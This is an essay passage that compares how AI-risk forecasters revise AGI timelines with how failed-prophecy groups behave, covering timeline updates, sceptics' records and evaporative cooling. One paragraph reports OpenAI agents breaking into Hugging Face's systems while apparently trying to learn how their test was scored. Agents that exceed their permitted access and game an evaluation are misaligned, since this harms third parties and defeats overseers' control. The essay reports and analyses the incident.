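Two weeks after GPT-5's release, The Atlantic published *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025). Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, told Wong that he doesn't save for retirement because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave a similar reason. Soares's remark is poor evidence of how he reacted to GPT-5, because Wong had spoken to him earlier in the summer, probably before the release. The headline and date nonetheless make the article look like a report of believers growing more fervent after a setback. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of AI 2027 did mention a change, telling Wong that they had moved their dates for superintelligence later.

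Garrison Lovely's interviews for MIT Technology Review, which he introduced on Obsolete, are more useful because he asked about the setback directly. Most of the people he interviewed said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher. People in this field find it harder to admit that their predicted dates were too early than that they were too late, though a change this small is easy to admit.

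Their concern about AI hardly changed. They still wanted stronger regulation and thought the disappointment over GPT-5 was more of a distraction than a lesson. This is consistent for someone like Stuart Russell, who had argued for years that the danger doesn't depend on AGI being near. It is harder to reconcile with the position of Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, who told Wong that "we're two years away from something we could lose control over". His warning relied partly on the danger being near, so a delay ought to weaken it.

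Helen Toner explained her continuing urgency by pointing to the long-term change in forecasts. Before ChatGPT, she told Lovely, people generally expected AGI to be many decades away, and now they mostly expect it within a few years to 20 years. Expert surveys also show forecasts moving closer. By her argument, a single bad year can't matter much, because moving from five years to eight still leaves AGI far closer than people generally thought in 2015. That seems right, but anyone who uses this argument should be able to say what date would be late enough to make them relax.

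Wong reports that some organizations founded to prevent extinction were starting to work on job losses, privacy and deepfakes, because the failures of existing chatbots had become impossible to ignore. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who doubts the extinction scenario, told him that a model in a hospital or a school is more dangerous *because* of its shortcomings. If she is right, a plateau would not be reassuring. It is unclear from Wong's reporting whether these organizations are broadening their work or looking for a cause that doesn't depend on their forecasts.

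Lovely's interviewees also feared losing influence, and worried that officials would treat one disappointing product as a reason to weaken the EU's AI law or California's new safety law. Kokotajlo called the posts by the White House advisers David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". The advisers had claimed too much, since no single model could prove that AGI was far away. But forecasts like Tegmark's had helped make an ordinary model look like a refutation, yet in the published introduction the interviewees mostly blame Washington.

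Lovely chose to interview prominent advocates, so anyone who quietly lost interest after GPT-5 would not have been on his list. His interviews show how committed members responded, but not how many people left the community.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that at the start of that year he had given a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029. He had also thought it plausible that models would reach an eight-hour time horizon by August. GPT-5 reached barely a quarter of that, and he lowered his estimate for full automation to 15 percent.

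He explained the cut by saying he thought AI would probably need to be completing month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability by the start of 2028 to automate research by 2029. Its horizon would have to double every 96 days to get there, but he expected it to double about every 170. A reader asked whether he was reading too much into one model, which OpenAI might have built to be cheap to run.

In April 2026 he went back up to about 26 percent. New models had beaten his expectations twice in a row, and he had tried them on very large programming projects. After an hour or two of written guidance, the AI did what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work. Redwood Research reports that he also found he had underestimated how much longer AI's time horizon was on easily checked programming tasks than on METR's tasks. He had expected it to be about four times as long, and it now looked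 more like 20 times.

The first revision multiplied his odds by about 0.53 and the second by about 2.0, so his estimate ended close to where it started, with 15 fewer months to go. Observers would have called him chastened if they had seen only the August revision, or said he was doubling down if they had seen only the April one. Both changes followed from evidence he described, and he warned that his numbers, which had drifted towards longer timelines in the week before he published, were unstable.

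Greenblatt also disputed other people's forecasts. In November 2025, he wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that he expected events to have clearly falsified Anthropic's forecast by the middle of 2027. Anthropic employs many people who worry about AI risk, so this was a disagreement within the AI-risk community.

The forecasting site Metaculus covers a larger group of people, but less precisely. To count as "weakly general AI" in one of its questions, a single system must pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on a school mathematics exam, and master an old Atari game. The criteria for the "first general AI system" are harder and include a two-hour conversation with suspicious judges and the assembly of a model car.

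| Metaculus question | Median in August 2025 | Median in between | Median in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | April 2027 | November 2027 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | July 2032 | June 2033 | October 2032 |

The harder question fits the pattern described so far, with its forecast date moving later after GPT-5 and earlier after the advances of 2026. The easier question's median moved 16 months later in 11 months, and it kept moving later while many close observers were shortening their timelines. This is probably because of the question's detailed requirements. AI companies have little reason to build one system that passes a particular Turing test and also plays *Montezuma's Revenge*, however good their models become at programming. The later median may mostly show that no one has tried to meet those requirements, though a critic could cite it as proof that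 AGI keeps getting further away.

### The reversal

Rob Wiblin hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice in areas such as AI safety. Early in 2026 he released an episode explaining why AGI timelines had been getting longer. By then they were getting shorter again, and he has since called the episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he ever published. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he tries to explain what he missed.

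The change began with Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that programmers could leave to work alone for hours. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, had dismissed AI agents as "slop" and said they would need another decade. Two months later he compared the new agents to an alien tool. OpenAI and Anthropic were soon earning more than $50 billion a year together. Wiblin thinks the claim that AI is useless is no longer credible.

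Wiblin could find no breakthrough behind this. Sceptics had said that AI agents would need to learn continuously on the job or form better models of the world, and as far as he knew, nobody had solved either problem. Companies had trained larger models for longer, and the models' error rate on each step fell until they could usually complete a long chain of steps. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, which combines 40 benchmarks, progress sped up in September 2024 and continued at about the new rate while opinion swung from gloom to excitement. A small, steady gain can make a tool suddenly worth using, so the excitement had some basis, but people who thought GPT-5 showed that progress had stalled had misread the trend.

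He thinks the evidence is mixed. METR's tasks are tidy programming problems, the kind AI companies can most easily train for. AI does much worse on untidy work. Researchers put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. The AI ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen couldn't cook them. On a new test of month-long office projects, the best model met every requirement about 3 percent of the time.

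Overall, Wiblin shortened his timeline by about a year. In January he would have been shocked to see AI research fully automated in 2027; by July he could imagine it, and he thought 2028 was plausible. He still thinks it could take until the mid-2030s. He also withdrew part of an argument from January, when he said that AI was becoming too expensive to run. A later analysis found that the cost of a successful task had stayed at around 3 percent of what a person would charge. This is a good record of revision, but he is a commentator reporting his impressions, and he never attached probabilities to "shocked" or "plausible".

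Paul Christiano, who had lost the mathematics comparison with Yudkowsky, wrote in March 2026 that events were at about the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines, evidently meaning the fast end. He thought there was no longer any strong measurement showing that transformative AI wasn't coming soon.

### Sceptics who expected stagnation

Critics who ask people worried about AI to acknowledge their failed predictions should also acknowledge their own. At the start of 2026, a writer at The Argument reviewed predictions about AI in 2025 and found that those based on "vibes" had done badly, including the assumption that something one hates can't matter economically.

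Gary Marcus enjoyed GPT-5's reception. In *OpenAI’s Waterloo?*, he described the press coming round to his view, and by his account even people who disliked him conceded that he had been right. He had forecast the disappointment in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, but he made that forecast by changing the 4 to a 5 in an essay he had written about GPT-4 in 2022. He believes the essay was right both times, yet he also says that people widely saw GPT-4 as a radical advance and that GPT-5 was merely incremental. If the same forecast fits both models, it can't be used to distinguish a radical advance from a disappointment.

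Marcus's claim that AI has "hit a wall" has the same problem. In August 2025 he said it meant "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." That describes almost any technology in almost any year. He was more specific in a list he drafted that summer and published early in 2026. He wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any domain in which language models act autonomously, and he compared their help with programming to autocomplete. Coding agents had made both statements out of date by the time he published the list, but he did not mention this.

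The list's main conclusion is still open. Marcus thought it absurd to expect solutions to all of the models' weaknesses within 24 to 36 months, a period that ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and the Stockholm café supports his view. He could also argue that coding agents rely on much more than the pure scaling he had criticized. He has admitted that he was wrong to assume OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something better, though of his mistakes this one damages his theory the least.

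The programmer Luu says in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* that Zitron, a writer and publicist, has a worse record. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but Meta's revenue rose 22 percent the next year and 30 percent in the first half of 2026. He thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He said in 2024 that models couldn't get much better, and in January 2026 that they were basically the same as a year before.

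Luu is openly contemptuous of Zitron, and his method leaves room for bias. He had ChatGPT list the predictions, read the posts behind them, and dropped those he thought unfalsifiable. He also treats Zitron's insults as probabilities of nearly 100 percent, although Zitron gave no numbers. But Luu sometimes sides with Zitron. Other critics had mocked Zitron for predicting OpenAI's collapse, and Luu points out that Zitron had actually said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and it did raise the money. Luu left that prediction out because he thought it was close to a tautology.

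Luu quotes a friend who had seen many people online insist that Zitron "isn't wrong, he's just early", the same timing defence that Tetlock heard from political experts. Others denied that Zitron had ever said models couldn't improve. Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time", and Luu found fewer dated predictions after that. Yudkowsky also stopped naming years after his early misses. So people who expect catastrophe and people who expect a bust can both respond to failure by making predictions that are harder to check, and they don't have to belong to anything like a sect to do so.

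### What the year showed about danger

Nearly all of this evidence is about speed. Anthropic's revenue and a model's time horizon bear on when AGI might arrive, not on whether anyone could control it. People easily move from the first question to the second. In 2023 Wiblin decided not to sign an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but by July 2026 he thought the benefits of slowing down were about to outweigh the drawbacks. His reasons are that less time remains and that many people inside the companies are scared. Having less time is a good reason to act quickly if the danger is real, but it can't establish that the danger is real.

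About a week after Wiblin recorded that episode, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This bears directly on danger because it shows that OpenAI didn't have its agents under control. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their test was scored. That fits the community's long-standing worry that a capable system given a target will pursue it through barriers its makers expected to hold. But people found the intrusion and the world recovered from it, so the incident was still far from extinction. Someone who thinks of AI as ordinary, badly secured software could also have expected a break-in, so the incident should most change the views of people who believed developers could already keep such systems within bounds.

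The companies' own warnings are harder to weigh. Wiblin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted the world to build the capacity for a coordinated pause, in case later evidence called for one. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to manage the speed of development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These people know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and a real slowdown would cost them money. But Wong notes that executives' alarm has been excellent marketing, and a company gives up very little by asking for the *capacity* to pause. A warning counts for more when the company publishes the evidence behind it or stops doing something profitable.

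## What the cases share and what a missed date might do to AI-risk groups

Festinger and his colleagues expected new fervour only from believers who met all five of their conditions. Two religious groups and two AI-risk groups compare as follows:

| Condition | Chicago group, 1954 | Camping's followers, 2011 | Yudkowsky's institute | AI 2027 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction that affects conduct | Yes, for a core | Yes | Yes, about the danger | Yes about the danger, much less about the year |
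| Commitment that is hard to undo | Yes for the Laugheads, less clear for others | Yes, for many | Partly | Partly |
| A belief that events could clearly refute | Yes | Yes | Yes for the early dates, no for the present claim | Only in part |
| A refutation that believers recognize | Yes | Yes | No | Not yet |
| Support from fellow believers | Yes, though much of it came from disguised observers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

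The Chicago group fits less well than its fame suggests, because few of its members were heavily committed and many were researchers in disguise.

Camping's followers fit best. In Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*, the reporter Tom Bartlett describes getting to know about a dozen of them before 21 May 2011 and keeping in touch with those who would still talk to him. An engineer in his mid-twenties had resigned from a job he loved. A retired engineer had spent well over half a million dollars, most of his savings, on newspaper advertisements and a motorhome painted with warnings. The younger man refused to discuss the possibility of error, telling Bartlett, "This isn't a prediction because a prediction has a potential for failure."

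When no earthquake came, believers could see that something had gone wrong. Camping decided that 21 May had been "an invisible judgment day", according to a New York Times report quoted in Aphelis' *If six o'clock rolls around and there are no major earthquakes* (2011). Recruiting then fell, although the 1956 hypothesis predicts a burst of it at this point. Believers came to think that God had closed the door to salvation and that nobody was left to save. They held no public displays before 21 October, the date they had long expected the world to burn.

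Their conviction fits the hypothesis better. Bartlett had the impression that people who had risked little gave up, while those who had risked almost everything searched the Bible for a new explanation. But a young musician who had put his life on hold for four years later wrote that he had lost "an incredible amount of faith". A dozen people are too few to settle the matter, and the ones who stopped talking to Bartlett may have reacted differently.

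The conviction at Yudkowsky's institute is clear, since its president has stopped saving for retirement. The commitment is only partly hard to undo, because staff can't get back the years they have spent on the problem but can find other work. The institute doesn't meet the refutation condition. Yudkowsky's early dates were specific, but the last date in his forecast for the institute's AI passed years after he had abandoned the plan behind it. His present claim is about what happens if somebody builds a superintelligence, and nobody has built one.

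### Why probabilities don't fail overnight

The AI 2027 authors attach probabilities to their dates. In November 2026 they put the chance of AGI, in their top-expert sense, before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. That leaves a 35 to 65 percent chance that 2028 begins without it, so that outcome can't refute them the way the absence of the predicted flood refuted Dorothy Martin.

Dates further out provide better tests. In August 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 90 percent chance that an automated coder would exist by April 2030, while Lifland's median was January 2030. If April 2030 passes without one, Kokotajlo will have given that outcome a 10 percent chance and Lifland nearly 50 percent. A reader who had trusted the two forecasts equally should then favour Lifland's by almost five to one. Kokotajlo would have a lot to explain, though he could truthfully say he had allowed for a miss.

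A forecaster whose confidence slips by a point or two a month never has to choose, at a single moment, between giving up a belief and explaining away its failure. The hypothesis in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) is therefore a poor guide to her behaviour. She also misses the occasion when people most often notice that they were wrong. Such forecasters can be expected to err as Tetlock's experts did, by revising in the right direction but not by enough.

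The public may hold a simpler version of the forecast. Somebody who remembers only the title *AI 2027* may think it promised AGI that year, and may have made plans on that basis. The conditions could therefore apply to some of a forecaster's followers but not to the forecaster.

### Evaporative cooling

A group can look more fervent after a failure even though none of its members has become more convinced. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, took this idea from a method of cooling atoms. Physicists hold the atoms behind an energy barrier that only unusually fast ones can cross. Each atom that escapes takes more than its share of the energy, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. Yudkowsky suggested that doubters leave a group in the same way, which makes the group less moderate. His example was the member of Martin's group who walked out just after the saucer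 failed to land. He asked whether an average member or a relatively sceptical one would be the first to get fed up.

Imagine a group of ten in which each member states how confident they are in the group's belief:

| | Five doubters | Five firm believers | Average of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |
| Just after it | 50% | 85% | 67.5% |
| Once the doubters have left | gone | 85% | 85% |

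Every member has lost ten points, but the group's average has risen by 7.5. A visitor who came before the failure and again a month later would probably report that the believers had doubled down.

Yudkowsky added that the people who stay then hear only one another and may become more extreme. Psychologists call this separate process group polarization. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) describes how people who deliberate together often end up with more extreme versions of their original views.

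To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after the failure, including those who leave. If departures explain the change, the average confidence of all ten original members falls to 67.5 percent, and the five who stay are less sure than they were. If individuals double down, some who stay will report more than 95 percent, which could happen even if nobody leaves. If polarization is the cause, confidence would rise later, over weeks of discussion among the people who remained. Surveying only the current members at each date would miss these differences.

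No one seems to have collected such figures for a failed prophecy. One of Bartlett's believers, a father of three, comes close to the example. After 21 May he was so shaken that he apologized on Facebook to friends he had tried to convert. He stayed, and by October he was fairly but not completely sure of the new date. He left when that date passed too, and concluded that he had been "part of a cult". Waverers may not always leave first, though, since most of the few known defectors from Leland Jensen's sect in Missoula had been central to the group.

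Yudkowsky started from the claim, based on *When Prophecy Fails*, that cults often come back from a shock with more belief and fanaticism. Kelly's archival findings remove much of the support for that claim. Martin's group was gone within weeks, so the early departures didn't leave behind a more fanatical core. Martin seems to have worried about even her closest follower, Charles Laughead. When she heard in her hideout that the Laugheads had sold their house, she asked whether Charles had sounded as if he was "selling out".

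The other examples in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* don't show that a failed prediction makes a group more fervent. The Jehovah's Witnesses outlasted 1975, and the Unarians, another flying-saucer religion, outlasted the non-arrival of a space fleet that September, but their survival doesn't show that they became more fervent. When the novelist Ayn Rand's affair with her associate Nathaniel Branden came out, many of her followers left with him, and those who stayed were reportedly more fanatical. But this followed a scandal rather than a failed prediction, and Yudkowsky was repeating hearsay. His best example, which he saw himself, is a mailing list where a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them quit and the list shifted left politically, but that didn't involve a failed prediction either.

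The arithmetic is correct whenever its assumptions hold, but we lack evidence that they usually hold after a prediction fails. In the AI-risk community, a missed date could even have the opposite effect. The people with the shortest timelines would have been the most wrong, while those who had expected AGI in 2050 would have no reason to leave. The remaining community could then be more moderate about dates. It might still be more extreme about the danger, if most of the people who left had never thought the danger very large.

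### What helps and hinders honest revision

Forecasters who have published a probability with a date and a definition can't easily misremember what they predicted. The young engineer who had told Bartlett in an interview that the date was beyond doubt later maintained that he had never claimed to be certain. When Bartlett read him the transcript, he seemed surprised at what he had said.

The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have often challenged people who fear AI to bet on it, and have used refusals to dismiss those people's ideas. In *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong writer finds this frustrating but accepts that it has some merit. Someone who expects a gradual catastrophe that harms the AI companies could bet against the chipmaker Nvidia, or buy investments that gain when markets swing. But if the companies prosper right up to a sudden disaster, those bets lose money even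 though the fear was justified. A bet on extinction can't pay the winner, so refusing one is weak evidence of insincerity. Money also doesn't necessarily change a sincere believer's mind. The Family Radio members whom Augenblick and colleagues tested turned down $500 and kept believing in their predicted date.

Criticism from inside a group can help if people voice it in time. Yudkowsky thought the title *AI 2027* sacrificed credibility for short-term attention, but he expected to be ignored, so he didn't object. A member of the team later told him that they would probably have changed it if he had complained before the launch. He may have been wrong to expect to be ignored, but many people in a small community must also guess whether colleagues they will see again would listen to them.

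People resist revising their beliefs partly for social reasons. Third Bit's *Changing Minds* (2026) argues that people change their minds roughly as the evidence requires when they have no emotional stake in the subject, but not when the belief marks them as members of a group. Giving up such a belief can mean leaving the group.

In the AI-risk community, the belief that marks membership seems to be that AI is dangerous, not that it will arrive in a particular year. Cotra, Greenblatt and the AI 2027 team have all changed their dates, apparently without losing standing. Someone who decided that superhuman AI would probably be safe would lose more. She might have to leave a job at a safety organization, explain herself to donors, and disagree with most of her friends about the concern that brought them together. So the community's good record of revising timelines is a poor guide to whether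 its members would revise their estimates of the danger. A field devoted to preventing a disaster also mostly attracts people who already think it likely, so their agreement is weaker evidence of danger than the same agreement among people chosen at random.

Public campaigns also make it harder to change a predicted date. An organization that has told legislators they have two years can't easily tell them later that they have fifteen. MIRI's campaign is less exposed to this problem because the title of its book gives no year. Leaving out the year makes the campaign easier to sustain, but it also spares MIRI a test that AI 2027 will face when its dates arrive.

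### Lives arranged around short timelines

Nobody seems to have published a survey that followed the same members of the AI-risk community before and after a failed prediction. The closest to direct evidence are accounts of personal choices, which come from people who chose to tell their stories.

Alice Blair entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023 and left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to return, according to Futurism's *AGI In the Sky*. Her job would still have a purpose if AGI came later than she feared, but she earns her living in the field she joined because of that fear.

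Other people have changed how they save. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI safety write, is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. A commenter gave reasons to use American retirement accounts even if one expects AGI soon, including that means tests usually ignore them and that some are protected from creditors after a lost lawsuit. In similar discussions, one parent described putting off a second child indefinitely after coming to expect AGI sooner in 2020. Another person went into counselling and took antidepressants, but kept saving for retirement while spending more freely.

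Some of these choices are harder to undo than others. Someone who skips $5,000 of savings a year for ten years ends up about $63,000 short if the money would have grown at 5 percent above inflation. Many people in well-paid work could recover from that. A couple who put off having a child for ten years may no longer be able to have one. If Festinger was right about commitment, the couple should find it harder than the saver to accept that the date was wrong, and the difficulty should grow with each year that AGI doesn't arrive. Researchers could test this by asking people now what they have given up, then asking the same people in 2032 what they believe.

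### If the early 2030s pass without AGI

Suppose that 2032 ends, no AI matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and governments haven't stopped companies from building one. (A ban would make the passing dates almost worthless as a test.) At least four things could then happen to the AI-risk community, and different parts of it could respond differently.

| Outcome | Precedent | Observable sign |
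|---|---|---|
| Decline | Martin's group, and Jensen's followers outside Montana | Donations, job applications and forum activity fall, and people leave for unrelated work |
| Lengthened timelines | Millerites who tried 1854 | New dated forecasts, which readers can compare with the old ones |
| Undated risk claims | Joanna Southcott's followers after Shiloh failed to return in 1820 | Fewer probabilities attached to years, with demands as urgent as before |
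| A smaller, more extreme remnant | Rand's followers after the split, on weak evidence | Moderates leave, and the average estimate of the danger rises among those who stay |

Kelly's work makes decline a serious possibility, but he also suggested that groups do better when their dates come from an authority that outsiders also accept. Most AI forecasters argue from benchmarks, spending and chip prices, which people can still trust after rejecting a particular forecast. In that respect they resemble the Adventists more than Martin's circle. A follower who relies mainly on Yudkowsky's judgement would have less left to trust after a failed forecast.

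Moving a predicted date later would be an honest response if the new date followed from probabilities the forecaster had already published. If those probabilities imply a delay of many years, a forecaster who moves her date by only two or three needs to point to new evidence.

Dropping the date is the easiest response to a missed prediction and the hardest to judge. Southcott's follower John Wroe won people over by leaving the date of Shiloh's return open. Bartlett points out that mainstream Christians also expect Christ to return without saying when, and their belief has lasted for centuries. A claim about AI can still be true without a date, and Yudkowsky may be right that naming years harms clear thinking. But people who stop giving dates also give up the argument that time is short.

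Outsiders would worry most about a remnant that turns extreme, but that outcome has the least evidence behind it. After years of failed dates, the members who stayed with Jensen spent their time on choir practice and committee meetings. A shrinking AI-risk community could become just as tame. Its members can make extremism less likely by following Yudkowsky's 2007 advice to wait well past the point at which expelling a dissenter seems justified. He warned that once a group removes its most awkward member, the next most awkward takes that place.

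### Whether resemblance is an argument

The critics have a stronger case than many of them make, because the two kinds of group can attract similar people as well as sharing a predicted catastrophe and a chance of rescue. Bartlett met several engineers, two financial planners and a mathematics major among Camping's followers. They won respect by finding intricate connections between verses, and their arguments were so complicated that hardly anyone could summarize them, let alone refute them. An accountant told him that the dates correlated "too strongly for it not to be important." Long AI forecasts with appendices may be similarly hard to follow. Cleverness and hard work didn't keep Camping's followers from being wrong, so critics can fairly ask why these qualities should reassure anyone about AI forecasts.

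Defenders answer that none of this bears on whether the claims are true. People who correctly expected a disaster would also leave their jobs, seek one another's company and warn strangers. A volcanologist who begs a town to evacuate looks much like a prophet to anyone who hasn't checked the seismograph readings.

Resemblance can still carry some weight. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a group's warning is right. She expects 80 percent of groups that raise false alarms to look like sects, and 50 percent of groups whose warnings are right. After noticing the resemblance, she should lower her estimate:

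0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 14 percent

If she thinks correct warners would look just as strange as mistaken ones, her estimate stays at 20. Either way, the resemblance is far too weak as evidence for critics to dismiss the warning without examining it.

How much the resemblance should count depends on whether outsiders can check the evidence themselves. People who don't fear AI can run the same benchmarks and look up the same chip prices, whereas Camping's calculations persuaded only those who already accepted his way of reading the Bible. When others can check a published measurement, the personal choices of the person who made it, such as whether to save for retirement, hardly matter. But outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, so they can reasonably ask what the people who made it already believed and what those people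 would lose by changing their minds.
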